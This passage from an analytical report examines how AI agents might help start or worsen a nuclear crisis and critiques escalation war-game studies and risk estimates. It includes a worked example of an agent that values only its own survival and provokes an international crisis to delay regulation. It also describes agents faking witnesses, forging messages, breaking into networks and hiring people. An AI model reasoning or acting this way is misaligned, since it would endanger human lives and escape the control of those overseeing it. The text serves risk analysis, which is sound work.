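| One side attacks | A leader thinks that waiting is more dangerous than war | Leaders' fear of retaliation, and every safeguard on a launch order |

A lot depends on how far A's analysts trust the account, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that, before the report, they put the chance that B has dispersed its warheads at 5%. The account would report a real dispersal 80% of the time, and an honest analyst would report one by mistake 1% of the time. After the report, the chance is

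0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 81%

Now suppose the analysts assign a 10% chance that the account is fraudulent and would publish the claim whatever B had done. A then photographs the base with a satellite that detects a real dispersal 70% of the time, and sees no sign of one.

| How the analysts see the account | Chance of dispersal after the report | After the satellite finds nothing |
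|---|---|---|
| Certainly honest | 81% | 56% |
| 10% chance of fraud | 28% | 11% |

A little suspicion protects A better than a single satellite observation does. Warheads are a good subject for a lie because they are small and easy to hide, so a satellite can't settle whether the claim is true.

The sixth step can mislead A. Once A goes on alert, B has a good reason to actually disperse its warheads, to protect them. A may then see the dispersal in satellite photographs and take it as confirmation of a report that was false when the agent published it. The photographs would not show that B was responding to A's alert.

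### Several witnesses, one author

One account can be wrong, so a careful service looks for a second source. In the example above, a second account that seemed honest and independent would raise the chance from 81% to 99.7%. But if the same group of agents runs both accounts, the chance should stay at 81%.

Agents that can share a plan and divide the work, as some already do, could prepare such witnesses well in advance. One might be the missile analyst, another a resident who hears convoys at night, and a third a small seller of satellite images. Each would need its own history and a modest record of accurate claims. The press could unintentionally make a claim look better supported than it is. If one newspaper quotes the analyst and a second quotes the first, a hurried official might count three sources when there is only one.

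The agent that invented several people during AISI's July 2026 test used the same method on a small scale, and it failed. Deceiving specialists with invented people for years would be much harder. If one model runs all of the invented people, they may also share writing habits or make the same odd mistake, so an investigator who exposes one could find the others.

### Hoax calls, false flags and hired violence

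Panda's other routes are faster. An agent could break into a poorly protected communication network and forge messages from one government to another. A human hoaxer did something similar by telephone in November 2008, during the Mumbai attacks. He called Pakistan's president, pretended to be India's foreign minister and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on alert. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, resolved the confusion by phoning the real foreign minister, who said he had made no such call. This is probably the best evidence that a forged message can make a nuclear state put its forces on alert.

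In a false-flag cyberattack, the agent would attack state A and leave traces that point to state B. Acton argued that even an intrusion not meant to provoke a war can look like the start of one, and an agent that forged evidence would be trying to cause that mistake. Panda adds that catching the agent might not help, because in a deep crisis, without firm proof of where the agent came from, A may decide that B controls it.

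An agent could also pay criminals or a militia to start violence on a disputed border. Of Panda's routes, this one has the clearest precedent for causing fighting between nuclear states, although people were the instigators. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and India bombed a target inside Pakistan. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days in May. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. Hiring gunmen would be harder, because they may keep the money and do nothing, or turn out to be working for the police.

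Finally, an agent could use any of these tricks against an ally that a major power has promised to defend. The ally would ask for help, and its protector would have to decide whether to risk war on the ally's behalf, as in the Cold War, but in a crisis started by an AI system.

### Why an agent might want a crisis

An agent could provoke a war without hating people or wanting a war. Panda expects that reasonably well-behaved agents would not aim at nuclear war, but he worries about more ordinary goals, such as getting more computing power or beating a rival agent. In his example, two nuclear states are each moving to restrict advanced AI and the computers it runs on. If the restrictions would cut off the computers an agent depends on, the agent could benefit from a crisis between the two states because it would keep their officials busy.

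Suppose, for illustration, that an agent cares only about staying in operation. New rules give it a 40% chance of surviving. A crisis would delay the rules and raise that to 70%, but it also carries a 1% risk of a nuclear war that would destroy the agent along with the power grid. Its chance of surviving if it provokes the crisis is

0.99 × 0.7 ≈ 69%

which is much better than 40%. On these numbers, provoking a crisis would remain the better choice until the risk of war reached about 43%. The agent gets this result without attaching any value to war, simply because it attaches none to the people who would die.

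An agent that needs data centres has a strong reason to keep nuclear weapons away from them. This would deter an agent that judged the risk correctly and had better options. It usually would have them. Moving to a country with looser rules, for example, is cheaper than staging a crisis and much less likely to provoke military attacks by two states. An agent might still stage a crisis if it had no safer way out or underestimated how far the crisis would go. This reasoning also leaves out the influence that training is supposed to have on an agent's choices. Qu and colleagues think good training would make criminal behaviour much less likely, but they don't regard it as a complete safeguard, since an agent that depends on its earnings is under constant pressure to cut corners.

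### Fakes and persuasion so far

The clearest recent test of fabricated media came in the India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025. The Irregular Warfare Center's commentary describes AI-made audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, and fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. Both spread on social media within hours of Indian strikes on 10 May, and the fighting ended in a ceasefire the same day. The commentary claims that such fakes "could easily have spiraled" into a longer war, but it gives no source for the episode and identifies no decision that the fakes changed. The case shows that someone will make fakes about nuclear alerts during a war between nuclear states, but it is poor evidence that leaders act on them.

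The research on AI persuasion concerns ordinary people. In a study that *Science* published in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 AI models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This bears on the danger indirectly, because a government under pressure from an angry public might have less room to back down. Nobody has published a test of how well AI persuades intelligence analysts, who can check claims against classified images.

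A leader whose only sign of a nuclear attack is a video, or a report of dispersed warheads, usually has hours or days to vet it. Chaudhry and Klein argue that missiles fly too fast for anyone to vet a convincing fake. But the ten or thirty minutes of a missile's flight begin when sensors detect a launch, and a video can't make satellites and radars detect one.

### Would states fall for it?

Leaders have often shown restraint after a severe provocation, and they can often wait to find out who was responsible. India did not attack Pakistan after the 2008 Mumbai attacks, in which gunmen from a Pakistan-based group killed more than 160 people. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. That November a missile killed two people in a Polish village, and early news reports blamed Russia. NATO waited, and within a day its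 leaders said the missile had probably come from Ukraine's air defences.

States also have many sources, but that helps only if they use them well. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an Iraqi informant known as Curveball invented a story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. He told it to German intelligence, and the US secretary of state repeated it in a speech to the United Nations, although American officials never questioned Curveball before the war. The invasion had other causes, but the best-funded intelligence services in the world had years to catch this one fabricator, with no crisis to hurry them, and still believed him because he told them what they already believed. A flood of material in a crisis, which Slovic and Lin warn about, would make such mistakes easier to make.

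Leaders can also become less restrained after repeated provocations, so a provocation like one they
 once tolerated may lead to war the next time. India held back after the 2008 Mumbai attacks, bombed one target in Pakistan after an attack in 2019, and struck far more widely after another in 2025.

The strongest objection is that nobody has found an agent like Panda's. The reply that such an agent could be well hidden is weak, because it would protect any claim about hidden things. The separate abilities are appearing, however. Agents already hold money, create false identities and break into companies. No known agent combines these with a steady income and the ability to pursue a plan for years. A human attacker could provide the money and persistence, but the scenario would then be Johnson's.

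On this evidence, an AI agent could plausibly help to start or worsen a crisis between nuclear states within a few years. A war would still require several bad decisions by people who have the time and motive to check the facts.

### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Neither government is publicly known to have used the channel to resolve an incident.

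It would be most useful for making an innocent explanation believable early on. If an American company lost control of its agents and they attacked a Chinese network, Washington could warn Beijing before Chinese investigators drew their own conclusions. If each government suspected the other of an attack, they could compare technical traces of it. They could also warn each other about an agent that neither controls, and such a warning would be easier to believe if they had discussed the possibility beforehand.

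ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, presents the two countries' earlier agreement on human control of nuclear decisions as only a starting point. The agreement does little to reduce this danger, because in Panda's scenarios a human makes every decision but has been deceived.

The two sides can share over a hotline only what they know. OpenAI needed nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which would be a long wait in a crisis. A denial alone settles little, but an offer to let the other side look at the base in question is much stronger evidence. A hotline also depends on both sides being willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The hotline also needs protection against forged messages, because an attacker could otherwise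 use it to send them.

India and Pakistan, where fakes have already circulated during a war, are not part of the arrangement. The Irregular Warfare Center's commentary says they have no crisis hotline "worthy of the name". This slightly overstates the problem, because their chiefs of military operations agreed the 2025 ceasefire by telephone.

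## AI advisers in a nuclear crisis

A leader could take a step towards nuclear war on bad AI advice even if no attacker had entered a network or forged a message. The advice could come from a system that the leader's own staff had installed and trusted.

### How advice narrows a decision

Suppose satellites photograph trucks leaving a rival's missile base. An AI system that sorts intelligence puts the photographs at the top of the president's briefing and leaves out an old report that the trucks leave every spring for an exercise. It then estimates a 70% chance that the rival is preparing for war, although there are no past nuclear wars to check such an estimate against. It recommends three responses, all of which raise the alert level. The system does all this in two minutes. A human staff might have needed three hours, and in that time someone might have called an analyst who remembered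 the exercise.

The president still makes the decision, but the AI system has selected the evidence, estimated the rival's intentions and left out the option of waiting. The mistake in selecting evidence also makes the later steps look sound, because the estimate follows from the evidence that remains.

AI can also reduce the number of people who might object. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American army corps using the Maven software needed only 20 people to match an Iraq war targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff. That leaves far fewer people who see the evidence and might notice something wrong with it.

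### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy or the importance of the task justifies. It causes errors of commission, such as when an officer accepts the system's mistaken report of a missile launch, and errors of omission, such as when an officer ignores a suspicious radar track because the software raised no alarm.

More accurate software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of over-reliance with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose one system gives bad advice 10% of the time and its users catch 90% of its mistakes. They then act on bad advice in 1% of cases. If a better system is wrong only 3% of the time, but its users trust it more and catch only half of its mistakes, they act on bad advice in 1.5% of cases.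 An officer who had seen a warning system be right for ten years might also find it harder to reject a false alarm than Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when the Soviet system was new and he distrusted it.

People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

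Kahn and colleagues had already run an experiment on the public when, in May 2025, they repeated it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to see how future officers compare. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, a task described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was correct or incorrect at random, and the adviser's apparent reliability varied.

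The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This counts against the idea that military people are especially likely to obey a machine. But the cadets were students who filled in a 12-minute survey and faced no consequences for mistakes, and nobody has run such an experiment on a president with eight minutes to decide. Kahn and colleagues call their findings limited and can't prove that military training caused the difference.

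### Payne's simulated crises

Automation bias would matter less if the advice were reliably cautious. The best-known evidence that it might not be is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

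Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". Payne gave each rung a number that the models couldn't see. Complete surrender was −95, a return to the starting positions was 0, and all-out conventional war was 100. The first nuclear rung, an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, was 125. A limited nuclear strike on a military target was 450, and an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres was 1,000.

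Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that raised the action by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

| Highest rung reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or above (nuclear signalling) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or above ("tactical use") | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or above (strategic threat) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
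| 1,000 (strategic nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages are out of each model's 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two, and they include accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars began with lesser choices, at 950 and 725, which the game then raised to 1,000. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a game in which its prompt included a warning of an imminent enemy strike.

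Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more willing to escalate. In games with no deadline other than a 40-turn maximum, it reached 450 in one of its six appearances and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached 450 in all eight appearances and won six. Payne suggests that its training, in which human raters reward harmless answers, had made it reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance.

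However, the games with deadlines also used different stories from the open-ended ones, which were about alliances and rising powers. In one game with a deadline, the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and in another, defeat meant the end of the regime. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

No model made a concession in about 650 decisions, although eight of the 30 available actions involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most peaceful action they chose was returning to the starting positions, which they did 45 times. Payne finds this alarming and thinks that models may learn in training how to escalate but not how to give in, or may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

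The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs, and a side that got five points ahead won outright. A side that made a concession therefore usually lost points. Threats to destroy cities earned much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded a small nuclear strike. Payne doesn't say that he told the models the formula, but they received the results of every turn.

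### What the "95%" counts

The most widely quoted result is that models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne uses the figure for two different results. In 95% of the games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which could mean no more than an announcement. In 95% (20 of 21), at least one side reached 450 or above, which he labels tactical nuclear use.

Accounts of the war games have confused nuclear signalling, threats and use. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* said that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported that at least one tactical weapon was used in 20 of 21 matches. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gave 95% as the share of games in which at least one side signalled, but this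 happened in every game.

The Tom's Hardware version follows Payne's wording but may overstate the number of games with a nuclear strike. The rungs at 850 and 950 count as "450 or above", but they are threats. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, and a game with such a threat and no strike would still be among the 20. An accident could also have pushed a threat past 450. The 95% is therefore an upper limit on the share of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon.

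Excluding the last turn of each game, the models chose nuclear weapons (actions at 450 or above) in 28 of roughly 600 decisions, or about 5% of the time.

Summaries have misreported a second figure in the same way. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear use, and Payne wrote the same in his summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026). In the paper, the 25% covers all 268 nuclear-level actions, including mere announcements. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another. These lower figures somewhat strengthen his finding that nuclear threats rarely worked, though 28 cases is a small sample.

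### Earlier games and a test of advice

Payne's study followed two well-known experiments from 2024. In each run of the first, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, copies of one model played eight invented nations over 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models in that experiment escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

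*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) partly repeated Rivera's experiment and reported that simple interventions substantially reduced escalation. A tendency to escalate is less worrying if users can easily reduce it, provided they know about it before a crisis.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, came closer to testing advice by asking eight models to recommend a course of action to a real state in 151 expert-written scenarios. Of these, 76 were about escalation and offered five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Every model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

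The models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of their answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22% of answers depending on the model.

This looks like a contradiction of Payne, especially as GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, but the two rates count different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one nuclear strike would be

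1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

A model that almost never recommends a nuclear strike may still recommend one at some point in a long crisis.

The models' inconsistency may be a bigger problem for advice than their aggression. When given each prompt about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would not discover this inconsistency, and one who wanted a particular answer could keep asking until the model gave it.

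The advice also depended on which state was asking. The average share of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be appropriate, because states have different nuclear policies. They didn't put the questions to human experts, so their study can't show whether the models threaten nuclear force more readily than people would.

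### From games to governments

Payne's models could act, whereas an adviser can only make recommendations, which a leader can reject. The models also played characters, one of whom Payne's prompts described as an unpredictable leader with a high tolerance for risk. Gemini's explanations of its moves sometimes cited this description.

Changes to a game can affect the outcome more than the choice of model. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear states. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Then the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis became a nuclear war. They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also make any move instead of choosing from a menu,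 so the instruction may not be the only reason their first two results differ from Payne's.

The language of the prompt can change whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models had refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the question was a move in an academic game. An experiment presented as a game may therefore record choices a model would refuse to make if asked directly.

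Panda and Reddie blame the texts the models were trained on. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve at length but rarely discuss how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they express their doubts in private meetings whose records no model was trained on. League and Dawson saw clear imitation in their Napoleonic war games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the models' advice any safer.

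Human players also escalate in games, as some did in the war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite. League and Dawson think games give people a strong bias towards action. Lamparth's comparison suggests models can be more aggressive than experts, but Payne's study had no human players, so nobody knows how people would have behaved under his rules.

Payne anticipated some of these objections. He writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that his scenarios are deliberately artificial. He also denies that the Cold War setting determined the results, because each model kept its own style on both sides, and three models with the same prompts behaved very differently. This is a good answer to the charge that the story dictated every move, but it doesn't address whether the scoring pushed all three models towards escalation, and the refusal to concede was the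 one thing they had in common. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

He argues that the results should be taken seriously because AI already supports military analysis, and because a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be restrained in another. The evidence supports this argument, but not a prediction that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war in 95%, or any other particular share, of real crises.

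### When two AI systems answer each other

If both sides in a crisis use AI advisers, the result could be the "artificial escalation" that Chaudhry and Klein describe, in which the systems lead each other to escalate without any shared aim. Suppose each system recommends a response 20% stronger than the rival's last move, which looks like a modest precaution on its own. After ten moves, the response is about six times as strong as the first (1.2^10). If each had recommended a response 10% weaker, it would have fallen to about a third of the first.

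Writers on this danger often compare it to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. An investment company's computer program began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. American share prices fell by about 9% at the lowest point and recovered most of the loss within the hour. None of the firms had planned a crash, although prosecutors later charged a British trader whose fake orders, they said, had contributed to it.

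The comparison with the 2010 flash crash is right about the mechanism, but it exaggerates the danger in one way and understates it in two others. The trading programs acted by themselves in fractions of a second, while people who fear the consequences decide whether to follow a nuclear adviser's recommendation. But the fall in futures prices stopped after the exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds, and no authority can impose a pause on two hostile states. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of the worst trades the same day. A missile launch can't be cancelled, and even an alert is hard to reverse once the other side has moved its own forces in response.

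Payne's games provide some evidence about such interactions. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. His prompts invited the models to tell their opponents when an escalation had been accidental, but no model did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. The result also depended on which models played each other. When Claude played itself, the game reached the nuclear rungs on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, whereas GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted all 40 turns and never went above the lowest nuclear rung. A state that tested only its own adviser could miss the danger, since it wouldn't know how its rival's system would respond.

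### How AI advice could lower the risk

AI could also make leaders more careful. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that the most stabilising use of advanced AI may be to explore how crises could develop. Such simulations could show leaders before a crisis which of their plans tend to escalate out of control and which leave room to stop. But the simulations may be wrong for all the same reasons as Payne's. They are more useful for finding dangers that planners have overlooked than for estimating how likely a war is.

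During a crisis, a leader could ask an AI system to look for innocent explanations. Claude, one of the models in Payne's study, did this without being specifically told to. In the scenario that warned of an imminent enemy strike, it noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it might cause the war the action was meant to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. It escalated later in the same game and won, but a human adviser who raised the same doubt on the first day would have helped the president.

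Better analysis of warnings could give leaders more time. By Barrett and colleagues' formula, if officers need an average of three and a half minutes to resolve a false alarm and have seven, the chance that they run out of time is e^(−2), or about 14%. If AI halved the average time needed, the chance would fall to e^(−4), or about 2%.

The benefit disappears if leaders use the faster analysis to decide sooner. If they also cut the seven minutes to three and a half, the chance returns to 14%. A state can keep the benefit by leaving its own deadline unchanged, but it would struggle to prove to a rival that it had done so.

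## Published estimates of how likely this is

Most published numbers about AI and catastrophe don't measure whether AI agents could help start a nuclear war. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study from May 2025, assessed whether AI could kill every human being. It is easy to mistake for an assessment of the risk of nuclear war because it includes a nuclear scenario and reaches a reassuring conclusion about it.

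### RAND's extinction study

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes the study he led. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if some people survived.

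The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes a RAND study on three ways AI might lead to nuclear use. A government might deliberately put AI models into its nuclear decision chain. AI might deceive the people in charge with slanted messages about an adversary or manipulated technical data. Or AI might take control without authorisation if safeguards weakened. The researchers found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

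Vermeer's explanation is about what would happen after a nuclear launch, not whether AI could cause one. He supposes that an AI system could somehow fire all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine states own. The explosions still couldn't reach everyone, because people live too far apart. Fires in the most fuel-dense places would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Because RAND was looking for ways AI could cause human extinction, a war that killed most of humanity would not qualify.

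The researchers were less reassuring about the other two threats. They couldn't rule out extinction by disease, although a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. They thought a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but it was unclear what AI would contribute. They also noted that an attacker could combine methods, for example by firing nuclear weapons at the survivors of a pandemic.

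Vermeer lists four things that an AI system would need to cause extinction, and concludes that it would fail if it lacked any of them. An AI system would need much less to help start a nuclear war.

| What AI would need for extinction | Would it need this to help start a nuclear war? |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | No. It could be pursuing another goal or following a person's orders |
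| Control of key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons | Only if it launched the weapons itself |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing | For a deception, yes. An intrusion could also cause alarm because operators noticed it |
| The ability to keep going without people to maintain it | No |

Vermeer also says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. A nuclear war, however, could start by accident, as the false alarms of the Cold War showed.

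### The reply to RAND

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that warns about threats to humanity's survival, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argues that an AI system wouldn't have to kill everyone directly, because it could force people to give up control and then kill them later, by any method and over any length of time. As an example, it cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. It also objects that an AI system much cleverer than the researchers needn't limit itself to the three methods they considered.

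The Observatory is right that many people who worry about AI fear a permanent loss of control, which RAND didn't test. But the Dutch example is poor evidence that a takeover would be easy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could bomb more cities. German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain over the following year, but the German army had not invaded, and Britain fought on. An AI system would need an equivalent of that army. The reply suggests that it could manipulate people through the media or hire them with stolen money, but doesn't explain how either would lead to control of a country. When one reader complained that the reply gave no concrete example, the Observatory answered that a ruler can order part of a population to kill the rest. That explains what might follow a takeover, but not how the takeover would happen.

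The reply is more useful on the nuclear scenario. According to the reply, RAND's full report treats two of the three routes, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks that fall short of extinction only because a single nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everyone. If that reading is right, the study is little reassurance about nuclear war. RAND researchers' conclusion that AI could not yet bring about nuclear use is more relevant than the finding about extinction, but it is about the AI systems and safeguards of 2025.

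### What forecasters were asked

The Forecasting Research Institute has run some of the largest studies of both nuclear and AI risk. Participants include experts on each subject and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Event | Who answered | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 89 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction by 2100 | The same group | 0.07% |
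| Nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | The same group | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than ten million people by 2045 | 110 nuclear experts, published in 2024 | About 5% |
| The same event | 41 superforecasters, published in 2024 | 1% |

In 2022, superforecasters thought a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity was more than 50 times as likely as one that killed everyone. We can therefore infer very little about the chance of a nuclear war from an estimate of the chance of extinction.

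None of these figures is an estimate of the chance that AI agents will attack together and cause a nuclear war, and nobody can work it out from them. Even if the experts' 5% is right, AI might account for almost none of it or most of it. The experts also answered before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which might have changed some of their minds.

Estimates of the chance of nuclear war differ even when AI plays no part. Barrett and colleagues' model of nuclear war by mistake gave a median of 0.9% a year, or about 17% over 21 years. That is more than three times the experts' estimate for the period to 2045, even though the experts considered every cause of nuclear war. The model's figure may be higher partly because it counts any launch, while the experts were asked only about wars with more than ten million deaths.

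Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe differ much more. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a "concerned" group put it at 25%. The organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so a gap of this size was to be expected. Public guesses are even further apart. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any number a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, so two people who give the same number may be estimating different outcomes.

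The Federation of American Scientists attributes part of the disagreement to what people compare AI to. People who compare it to electricity expect institutions to adapt to it over decades, while those who compare it to an unfamiliar intelligent species expect it to act for itself and can much more easily imagine a hostile group of AI agents.

### Why the links cannot simply be multiplied

A critic of the nuclear claim might estimate its four links separately (joint action, a break-in, a harmful effect and the failure of safeguards) and multiply the results. Suppose that each link looks 10% likely. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be

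0.1^4 = 0.01%

or one in 10,000.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a highly capable hostile AI system exists, and that each link is 60% likely if it does. To keep the overall chance of each link at 10%, its chance without such a system has to be about 7.4%:

0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.074 ≈ 10%

If the links are independent once we know whether the system exists, the chance of all four is

0.05 × 0.6^4 + 0.95 × 0.074^4 ≈ 0.65%

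This is about 65 times the first answer, even though each link taken alone is as unlikely as before. The result is higher because each link that happens makes it more likely that the hostile system exists, and therefore that the next link will happen too.

| Link | Chance that the hostile system exists, given the earlier links | Chance of this link, given the earlier links |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act jointly | 5% | 10% |
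| They break in | 30% | 23% |
| The break-in has a harmful effect | 78% | 48% |
| Safeguards fail | 97% | 58% |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 0.65%, but they are hard to arrive at by intuition.

All these inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 5% chance of a hostile system. Lowering that chance to 1% reduces the result to about 0.14%, and raising it to 10% increases the result to about 1.3%. Two people who agree on every other input could therefore reach very different answers if they disagree about whether anyone will build such a system.

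One link can also make another less likely. Officials who have just discovered a break-in may distrust their warning screens and wait longer before they act. If the first three links are independent and each has a 10% chance, but the chance that safeguards fail drops from 10% to 2% once all three have happened, the total is 0.002%. That is a fifth of the 0.01% that comes from multiplying four independent 10% chances.

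### Doing without a single probability

Some researchers think that nobody should put a single probability on such events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction from AI is too unlike past events to estimate its odds from experience, and that there is no good theory to calculate them from. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that for the most advanced AI, analysts can't list all the possible events. It suggests that analysts systematically imagine catastrophes, then estimate the probability and losses of each.

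These objections apply to some parts of a cooperative attack more than others. As Lohn points out, cyber intrusions are common enough to count. There is also a short record of false nuclear alarms, but none of AI agents causing a nuclear alert, so any estimate of how likely that is would be mostly a guess.

Lohn, who also co-wrote RAND's 2018 paper on AI and nuclear war, wants analysts to separate randomness from ignorance. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. There are three reasonable ways to state the chance of rolling a star, and each measures something different. You know at least one side has a star, so your "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you judge only by the three sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

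For an AI catastrophe, Lohn would have experts divide a total of one between certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is everything except N, and

probability = C / (C + N)

A single probability can hide very different opinions. The table uses Lohn's examples.

| | C | N | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
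| An expert who is sure of the odds | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
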